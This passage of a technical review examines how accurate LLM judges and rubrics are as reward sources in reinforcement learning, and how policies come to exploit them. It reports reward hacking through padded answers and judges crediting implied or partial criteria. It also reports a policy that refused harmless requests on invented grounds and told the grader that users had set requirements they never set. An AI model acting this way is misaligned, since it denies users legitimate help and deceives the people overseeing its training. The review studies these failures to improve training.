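A judge can also be much better at assessing some criteria than others, which changes how much each one counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by the difference between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. With yes-or-no verdicts, that difference is the judge's J on the criterion. A criterion with a weight of 3 and a J of 0.2 therefore has less influence than one with a weight of 1 and a J of 0.8.

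Fan and colleagues measured how these errors affect the ranking of whole groups of answers. With yes-or-no verdicts from Qwen3.6-27B on rubrics with 16 criteria, they put 89% of pairs in the right order but only 17% of full groups of six answers. Many of the failures were ties, which they counted as wrong. Using the judge's confidence in each verdict instead of a plain yes or no raised the share of correctly ordered groups to 37%.

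When a judge gives confidence scores, an extremely confident score on one criterion can outweigh the scores on several others. When Fan and colleagues limited how much any single criterion could contribute, a policy trained on the scores reached 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 without the limit and 43.3 before training.

### How accurately judges mark single criteria

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 verdicts about whether a model's answer met one requirement of an instruction. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met requirements that the judge accepts and the share of unmet requirements that it rejects. This equals (1 + J)/2, so a coin toss scores 50%.

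| Judge | Easier criteria | Harder criteria | J on harder criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% | 0.52 |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% | 0.70 |

GPT-4o, a common judge for this kind of task, was barely better than chance on the harder criteria. These figures overstate how often judges fail in ordinary use, because Pan and colleagues kept only criteria on which four judges had disagreed. They called a criterion easier if the four agreed after looking at it separately, and harder if two further judges had to settle it. One of those two was o3, which probably raised o3's own score. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 85% of a sample of 160, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

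Marking each criterion in a separate call was more accurate than marking the whole list at once. With written reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it marked criteria separately and 70.4% when it marked them together. Part of this gap probably arises because Pan and colleagues chose criteria on which the four judges had disagreed when marking whole lists. Separate calls cost much more, and *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes a single call for all criteria as normal practice.

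A score can depend as much on the choice of judge as on the quality of the answers. When three judges graded the same answers against the whole list of criteria at once, without written reasoning, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the criteria as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. When the judges graded each criterion in a separate call and wrote out their reasoning, their figures ranged from 62% to 74%.

### Training with a weak and a strong judge

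In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how such errors affect training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts. A sample of their rubrics averaged 26 criteria per prompt. Each subject had one run with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the reference reward.

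Before training, they compared both judges with the panel's majority vote on the original policy's answers.

| Judge and subject | Agreement | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The table gives errors as shares of all verdicts, so the false-positive rates, which are shares of the unmet criteria, are higher. The panel gave the original policy about 25% of the available credit in medicine and 30% in science. If similar shares of the criteria were met, the weak judge's false-positive rate was roughly 14% in medicine and 28% in science. J was then about 0.6 for the weak judge and 0.8 for the strong one. If the errors were random, training with either judge should have improved the policy, though more slowly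 with the weak one.

The weak judge's rewards kept rising after real improvement had stopped. In medicine, the reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose only from 0.30 to 0.36 before levelling off. With the strong judge, the training and reference rewards stayed close together.

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked this divergence with an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated

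exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

A high exploitation rate alone doesn't show that the policy has learned to exploit the judge. The error figures from before training imply that roughly 36% of the weak judge's credits on medical criteria were already wrong, close to the 39% at which its exploitation rate started. For the strong judge, the estimate is about 17% in both subjects, near the rates it kept throughout. The rise under the weak judge is therefore more informative than the level. It can come from more false credits or from fewer real improvements, and the flat reference reward suggests that real improvements were running out.

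With the weak medical judge, the exploitation rate of larger policies (14 billion and 32 billion parameters) also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The original policy scored 21.4%. Training with the weak judge raised the score to 29.3% at step 200, but it fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper's text puts the loss at a quarter, which doesn't match its scores.) Training with the strong judge raised the score to 31.9% at step 350, and it was still 31.6% at the end. The weak judge's reward didn't indicate that training should stop, but a measure based on the policy's log-probabilities did.

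There is less reason to trust the panel over the strong judge than over the weak one. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the panel members and the strong judge all scored about 80 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes by the panel. Each training condition also had only one run.

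All these judges marked the whole rubric in one call. When Mahmoud and colleagues had them mark each medical criterion in a separate call, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points, a much smaller effect than in *RubricEval*.

### Three ways of giving too much credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. They had one language model describe what went wrong in each case and another sort the descriptions. Nearly all the cases fell into three groups, illustrated here with invented lease criteria.

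| Error | Criterion | What the summary contains | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a compound criterion | States the notice period and that notice must be in writing | The notice period only | 36.0% |
| Crediting what is only implied | Warns that late notice can cost the tenant a month's rent | Advice to give notice on time | 34.6% |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | States that the notice period is two months | A paragraph about notice that gives one month | 29.4% |

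The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each type of error made up nearly the same share of the total for both judges. Those shares barely changed during training, so the policy didn't come to rely on one kind of error, unlike the policies that exploited trigger words.

Longer answers could produce all three. By the end of training, medical answers were 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one. An answer that covers more topics gives a lenient judge more to credit, whatever the rubric contains. This explanation fits the evidence, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by controlling for answer length.

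A judge's errors don't average out across criteria if they favour one kind of answer. Suppose a short answer and a long one each truly meet 10 of 25 equally weighted criteria, and the judge wrongly credits 10% of the unmet criteria in the short answer and 30% in the long one. The long answer then gets three more false credits on average, which adds 0.12 to its reward. With 100 criteria in the same proportions, the average advantage is still 0.12, but the random variation around it is half as large, so the judge favours the long answer more consistently.

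### Errors in the rubric

Even a judge that marks every criterion correctly can reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. To separate this rubric error from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original policy's answers with those of the policy trained with the strong medical judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it was not.

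They also scored the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities without using the rubric.

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the difference. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% was on criteria that require an answer to be correct or to avoid something. During training, the policy went from meeting 28% of the first kind, by weight, to meeting 43%, while its share of the second kind slipped from 52% to 50%. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than anticipating every false or irrelevant statement it might add.

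The judges' instructions may partly explain how strongly they preferred the original policy in the comparison without a rubric. The judges were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall score without the rubric was only 0.24 points lower than the original's, and its answers had not grown as much.

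Using the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the decline in overall quality by more than half in both subjects, but did not eliminate it. A better judge can fix only the part of the problem that comes from wrong verdicts. The harm from the rest depends on what is wrong with the rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment, reversing the criteria lowered a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some criteria out did much less harm.

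### Rubrics written without reference answers

Most developers can't pay experts to write a rubric for every prompt, so they have a language model write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues tested how much it helps to show that model a good reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and evaluated it on 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

| What the judge saw besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score |
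|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer was hardly better than giving the judge the reference answer and no rubric. When the model had a reference answer, it wrote rubrics that did about as well as the physicians' rubrics. The difference is too small to rank the two, since another run with apparently the same setup as the best one scored 37.2%.

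A more capable rubric writer may partly make up for missing reference answers. Without them, rubrics written by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 32.4% for rubrics written by the smaller o3-mini. But GPT-4o-mini appears to have judged answers in both training and evaluation, so some of the gains in these comparisons may reflect its particular errors.

### Is it worth splitting the judgement?

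Gunjal and colleagues' results support writing the criteria down more strongly than they support adding up separate verdicts. In every rubric-based run in the table above, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. This method did better overall than a weighted sum of verdicts, which Gunjal and colleagues consider brittle because someone has to set the weights by hand. A single rating also lets the judge mark an answer down for a serious fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

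A rubric helped a weak judge most. With Qwen-7B as the judge, adding the rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the score barely changed, from 24.9% to 25.0%. The benefit didn't shrink steadily as judges got larger. These scores came from medical rubrics written by a model.

A developer can check separate verdicts more easily than a single rating. Mahmoud and colleagues could calculate an exploitation rate only because the judge recorded which criteria it had credited, and a single rating would have hidden the three kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which a checklist judge trained better policies than reward models that were more accurate on a standard test.

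Splitting a judgement into criteria is most likely to help when each criterion covers one explicit requirement and the judge has a high J on the criteria that separate the samples. Breaking up a compound criterion removes the most common of the three errors, but it makes the list longer and doesn't catch faults that no criterion covers. A developer who adds up verdicts therefore also needs criteria for false claims and padding, with enough weight to offset the reward for including more content.

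## Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

Testing judges on a fixed set of labelled answers works for ruling out bad ones, but it is much less reliable for choosing between decent ones. Developers still have good reason to test many judges this way and train only with the most accurate, because testing is much faster than training. One of Liu and colleagues' full training runs took about 120 hours, while *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the time to test a reward model with 8 billion parameters at about eight minutes.

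### Better judges and better policies

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested judges that decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. Their test set has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer written by language models. At least two people checked every label. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with GRPO, using five of the judges in turn to supply the reward.

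| Judge | Accuracy on the test set | J |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 |
| math-verify (a rule-based program) | 67.0% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 |

(Half the answers are right, so J is twice the accuracy minus one.)

Training with Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b as judges produced significant gains. Yan and colleagues add that judges with weaker scores may make the policy worse. That would be surprising if the judges' errors were random, because J is positive for all five judges, so each should have improved the policy, though at different speeds. A decline would suggest that the policy learned to trigger some of the errors, or that J was lower on the policy's answers than on the test set.

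A more accurate judge also helped when it only filtered training data. Yan and colleagues drew 64 solutions per problem from a mathematics model and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the ones a judge accepted. Filtering with gpt-oss-20b gave better results on three test sets than filtering with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was 73% accurate.

Plesner and colleagues found a large difference between two judges on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems. During training, they had a Qwen3 model read each program and predict whether it would pass each unit test, instead of running the tests. The policy, Qwen3-8B, started with a reward of 0.487 on the held-out problems, measured by actually running the tests.

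| Source of the training reward | Best reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |

With the smaller judge, the policy peaked at step 39 and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the programs the smaller judge accepted were less often correct. The policy's decline may partly explain this, because a policy that writes fewer correct programs gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong one. Each judge also had only one run.

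The number of errors probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When Plesner and colleagues reversed every verdict in a random 40% of groups, the same policy still reached a best reward of 0.817 with only 60% of the verdicts correct. Whole-group reversals are a mild kind of error, and the smaller judge's mistakes seem to have been more harmful.

### Benchmark scores, selection and training

*RewardBench 2* lets researchers compare one accuracy score with both uses of a judge. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most of them, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing gets about 25%.

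For best-of-n, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick from 16 answers to each prompt by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model at an early stage of its training. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. A high correlation is expected because the benchmark also tests how well a judge ranks answers to the same prompt. The correlation would probably be lower with answers from a stronger model. Malik and colleagues tried several stronger models, but most of the 16 answers were already right, so the choice of reward model made little difference.

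They then trained the same policy with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table lists seven of the reward models by the model each was built from. The last two columns cover different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared.

| Built from | Benchmark score | After best-of-16 | After PPO |
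|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Llama | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The first three rows fit the rule that the sign of J determines whether training improves or worsens the policy. A reward model far below chance made the policy much worse, one close to chance left it unchanged, and one moderately above chance improved it a little.

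Above a benchmark score of about 50, more accurate reward models did not produce visibly better policies. Nine Tulu-based reward models, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. DPO, a simpler training method, had reached 60.3 on the same preference data, so the data or the policy may have limited the scores.

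The Llama-based reward model in the last row had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and made the best picks with best-of-16, but training with it barely improved the policy. A developer who chose a reward model by either measure would have trained a worse policy than the reward model at 49.8 produced.

*RewardBench 2* replaces an older benchmark, RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench went with worse results after reinforcement learning. Developers may have tuned their reward models to that benchmark. Malik and colleagues see a hint of this in their own data, where scores on the two benchmarks agreed less for other developers' reward models than for their own.

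In a study by Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), which Gupta and Joshi cite, a checklist judge also trained better policies despite being less accurate.

### Accuracy on answers the policy doesn't write

A test set measures a judge's accuracy on answers that usually come from a mixture of other models, but in training, only the judge's accuracy on the current policy's answers matters.

Malik and colleagues found two conditions under which a high benchmark score failed to carry over to PPO. In the first, the reward model was built from a different line of models than the policy, like the Llama-based one in the table. In the second, which did less damage, the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. They also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built from. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model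 and applying it to one's own model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

The type of question also matters. xVerify is a family of language models trained to check answers against a reference. On Yan and colleagues' test set, even its smallest version was far more accurate overall than the rule-based program.

| Type of answer | math-verify | xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | xVerify, 8 billion parameters |
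|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 85.6% | 79.6% | 93.8% |
| Mathematical expressions | 75.6% | 74.4% | 89.6% |
| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 88.8% | 95.2% |
| Text | 51.6% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| Average | 67.0% | 82.5% | 92.0% |

The small xVerify model's lead of more than 15 points comes entirely from multiple-choice and text answers. It was slightly worse on expressions and clearly worse on numbers, so switching to it would make the reward less accurate for a policy trained on problems with numerical answers.

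The judge also needs the same information in training as it had in the test. Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% of the answers correctly when it could see the reference answer and 78.9% when it could not. J fell from 0.92 to 0.58, so the model's accuracy with reference answers is a poor guide to how well it would judge on prompts that have none.

A judge's average error rate can also hide large differences between easy and hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems, but 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. Once a policy has mastered the easy problems, it has to learn mostly from the hard ones, where this judge is least reliable.

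Yan and colleagues' harder test set shows that the choice of answers can reverse the ranking of two judges. It contains 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. Qwen3-4B was 25 points more accurate than math-verify on the ordinary set, but on the hard set it scored 72.4% and math-verify scored 76.0%. Even these scores need care, because 71% of the hard answers are wrong and a judge that rejected every answer would therefore score 71%.

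### How far apart the scores are

Accuracy on pairs of answers measures only whether the judge gives the better answer the higher score. Suppose one judge gives a good lease summary 0.9 and a bad one 0.1, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Both judges rank the summaries correctly, but in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, where the reward directly sets the size of the update, the first judge's scores push the model towards the good summary over the bad one 40 times as strongly.

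*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) generalizes this in terms of *reward variance*, or how much a judge's scores differ among the policy's own samples. If the variance is low at the start of training, both the training reward and the true reward rise slowly. A less accurate judge whose scores vary more can therefore train a policy faster than a more accurate one.

GRPO removes part of this problem because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the advantages the same for both judges' scores in the example. But the division can't create a difference where all the scores are equal, and it also enlarges any random variation in the scores.

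The variance also depends on the policy, even for a perfect judge. If the judge gives 1 to good summaries and 0 to bad ones, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the policy's summaries that are good. That is 0.25 for a policy whose summaries are good half the time and about 0.01 for one whose summaries are good 1% of the time. With groups of eight, all of the weaker policy's summaries would be bad in 92% of groups, and it would learn nothing from those groups.

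A judge that gives partial credit for finding the right clause in the lease would misjudge more summaries. It could still train the weaker policy better, at least at first, because the scores would differ within more groups. The benefit might not last, since rewarding near misses stalled training in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

The best judge can differ from one starting policy to another, and a single benchmark score for each judge can't reflect that. This may partly explain why the Llama-based reward models failed with a Tulu policy, though low accuracy on Tulu's answers would also explain it.

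### Errors that a test set misses

A judge with high accuracy can still accept answers that no sensible test set would include. Gupta and Joshi report how often several judges accepted answers with no content, such as a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of them and GPT-4o 14.6%. In Yan and colleagues' test, the same two models had accuracies of 92.4% and 93.2%. The two sources used different prompts and questions, so the comparison is rough, but the prompts alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap in acceptance rates.

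Even a random sample of the policy's own answers can miss an error in the judge. Suppose one bad answer in 10,000 has a feature that always fools the judge. A test set with 1,000 bad answers has a 90% chance of containing none with that feature, and a single such answer would lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A training run that samples a million bad answers would include about 100 of them at the original rate. The judge would reward each of these, so the feature would soon become more common.

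A developer can look for such features directly, but the harm also depends on how often the policy produces them, which is why exposure should be measured too. Without that measurement, a change that raises the judge's accuracy can increase the harm, as happened when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their judge.

### Judges trained to imitate a stronger judge

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a judge's accuracy predicts the result of training. They used one strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as a *gold judge* and treated its scores as correct. The experiment had four stages.

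1. The gold judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce those scores. *Non-reasoning* judges gave a score immediately, while *reasoning* judges wrote out their thinking first. Most of the reasoning judges began by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning, then practised with a reward for getting close to its scores.
3. Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained on the smaller judges' scores, using GRPO.
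4. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

They measured each smaller judge's accuracy by comparing its judgments with the gold judge's on 738 answers. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Result according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
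| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | high scores |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | high scores |

(14B means 14 billion parameters.)

Agreement did not predict which policies would score well with the gold judge. The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, but policies trained with it got high scores. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, and its policies ended up with low scores. In every run, the training judge eventually gave the policies nearly full marks.

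Liu and colleagues tried several ways to prevent reward hacking with the non-reasoning judges. Larger ones delayed it and allowed a higher peak, but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original policy did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths they tried. The rubrics, which the gold judge wrote for each prompt, raised agreement by two points but did not change the outcome.

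More reasoning by the judge did help, as measured by the gold judge's scores. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8B judge that wrote about 43, 200 or 980 tokens (words or parts of words) before each score. These versions' agreement with the gold judge was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. The version that wrote the least led to the worst reward hacking, and the one that wrote the most led to the highest scores from the gold judge.

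The experiment's case for reasoning judges is weaker than it first looks. The gold judge's scores rose oddly, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters, trained with the 4B reasoning judge, had stopped doing what users asked. In the more than 100 answers they inspected, it consistently refused harmless requests on invented grounds and added text to persuade the judge that refusing was correct.

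The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even though its instructions were already to mark down text written to win points. Several further changes to the instructions did not solve the problem.

The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult technical prompts. The other two policies trained this way did not do as well as the Llama policy.

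Pairwise judging produced an even more effective version. An 8B reasoning judge that compared two answers at a time agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs, against 90.0% for a non-reasoning one. The non-reasoning judge led to reward hacking again. With the reasoning judge, the Llama policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Among other tricks, the policy claimed that the user had set extra requirements, which its answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine.

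### When the reference judge has the same weaknesses

In the runs with reasoning judges, the training and reference rewards rose together, so the usual sign of reward hacking was missing even though the Llama policy had become useless.

A likely explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the gold judge also learns its weaknesses. Answers that exploited the reasoning judges would then get high scores from the gold judge too. The non-reasoning judges had different weaknesses, so exploiting them lowered the gold judge's scores. Liu and colleagues did not test this directly, but it fits their finding that the high scores disappeared when the reasoning judges had not imitated the gold judge's reasoning. If so, the imitation did not prevent reward hacking, but only kept the gold judge from detecting it.

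Imitation can't be the only way that judges come to share weaknesses, because GPT-4.1 played no part in the training and still rewarded the misleading answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges carry only about as much information as two independent ones. The usual statistical formula for this is

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the finding uses this definition, ρ is about 0.44, and even 100 such judges would be worth only 2.3 independent ones. Adding more models to a panel then does little to expose an error that most of them make.

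The most important property of a reference judge is how often it accepts bad answers that the training judge also accepts. Suppose the reference judge accepts 10% of all bad answers, but 80% of the bad answers that the training judge accepts. Before training, the reference judge looks strict. If training then leads the policy to write only bad answers that the training judge accepts, the reference judge will rate 80% of them as good.

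This also affects how to read other experiments that use language models as the reference. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate, for example, counted only credits that all three models on their panel rejected. It would miss any error that even one of the three shared with the training judge, so a low rate for the strong judge is weaker evidence than it seems. Plesner and colleagues could see the decline in their run with the smaller judge because they based the reference reward on running the programs, and a persuasive comment can't make a wrong program pass its tests.

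## What happens when the model judges itself?

In most of the experiments so far, the judge was a separate model or program, so its errors were not necessarily linked to the policy's. But answer keys and strong judges are expensive, so some developers take the reward from the policy itself. The reward can be the policy's most common answer to a question, its confidence in a sample, or the grade it gives the sample when prompted. A policy that has learned a wrong answer tends to repeat it, give it high confidence, and grade it as correct. All three rewards are therefore least reliable on the questions where the policy most needs correcting.

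### When the majority is wrong

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the policy answer each question many times and used its most common final answer as the label. Each sample earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the label and 0 if it didn't. They then trained the policy on these rewards with GRPO as usual.

Suppose the policy answers a question ten times. Six samples share one wrong answer, three are correct, and one gives a different wrong answer.

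| Answer | Samples | Advantage with the correct label | Advantage with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wrong answer | 6 | −0.65 | +0.82 |
| Correct answer | 3 | +1.53 | −1.22 |
| Other wrong answer | 1 | −0.65 | −1.22 |

The vote rejects every correct sample and accepts six of the seven wrong ones, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong and J on this question is −0.86. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the majority is wrong, the share of wrong rewards equals the majority answer's share of the samples plus the correct answer's share.

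The update makes the shared wrong answer more common, so it wins the next vote more easily. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly this could happen. Training to completion on one round's labels would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the previous policy. With β = 1, the shares change as follows.

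| Rounds | Shared wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 80% | 15% |
| 2 | 92% | 6% |
| 3 | 97% | 2% |

Real training takes a small step before drawing new samples and voting again, so the policy moves in the same direction but more slowly. He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes, the policy ends up giving only that answer. If the six matching samples had been correct, the same arithmetic would have raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 97%.

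A larger vote doesn't fix this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes questions where the policy's most likely answer is wrong from those where a small sample happens to produce a misleading majority. More samples help only with the second kind. The example is of the first kind, and with its probabilities the correct answer would win a vote of eight samples about 18% of the time and a vote of 64 less than 1% of the time.

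The majority answer is often wrong on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

### Mostly wrong labels, mostly right rewards

When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, they used the model's most common answer to each problem as the label. Only 37% of these labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions. Even when the label is wrong, a wrong answer that doesn't match it correctly earns 0.

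If 10 of 64 samples share a wrong answer, 4 are correct and the other 50 are all different, the label is wrong but 50 of the 64 rewards are right. When the label is correct, every reward is right, so the overall figure of 92% implies that about 87% of rewards were right on questions with a wrong label.

This accuracy is only weakly reassuring, because the model initially solved just 12.9% of the problems. A judge that rejected every answer would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. When a question's label is wrong, the judge rewards samples that repeat the wrong answer and rejects correct ones. The useful signal comes from the 37% of questions with correct labels. It probably outweighs the effect of the wrong labels because sound reasoning, unlike a particular wrong number, helps with other problems.

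Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on the AIME 2024 test questions without their answers, which is why they call the method test-time reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on those questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Some of the problems may have been in its earlier training data, but Llama-3.1-8B also improved on MATH-500, from 48.6% to 63.7%.

The trained policy can outperform the majority vote it started from. On another set of competition problems, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above its original majority vote. Copying the first round's labels could not have achieved this, but later votes produced better labels as the policy improved.

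### What happens in longer runs

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems to see whether such gains last. At first, training with majority voting did as well as training with the correct answers. Later, the training reward kept rising while accuracy on other problems fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

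Better settings only postponed the decline. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the drift penalty and the number of samples for five kinds of reward, and the policy eventually got worse under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable choices, training still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

Four of the five rewards measured confidence instead of agreement. One was the average log-probability the policy assigned to the words in its own sample. These rewards also sharpen the policy's original preferences, but each has its own side effects. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer favoured short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting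 and self-certainty, a measure that compares the policy's predictions with a uniform guess.

To see what training did to individual answers, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model just became more certain of it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

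Average accuracy can hide the problems a model can no longer solve. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen because more consistent correct answers on some problems offset the loss of rare correct answers on others. A later vote cannot choose a correct answer that the policy has stopped producing.

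Tan and colleagues also consider a softer reward, which scores each sample by how common its answer is. This reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In the ten-sample example, the shared wrong answer would get 0.6, the correct one 0.3 and the other wrong one 0.1. The average reward is 0.46, so training would still make the correct answer less likely. They instead propose pooling the votes of several different policies. This brought performance to within 3.6% of training with correct labels, presumably because different policies share fewer mistakes.

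### The model's own verdicts

Voting needs short answers that a program can match, so it doesn't work for essays or advice. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models for these tasks. The model wrote several answers to a prompt, scored them using grading instructions, and trained with DPO on pairs of its higher- and lower-scored answers. The updated model then repeated the process.

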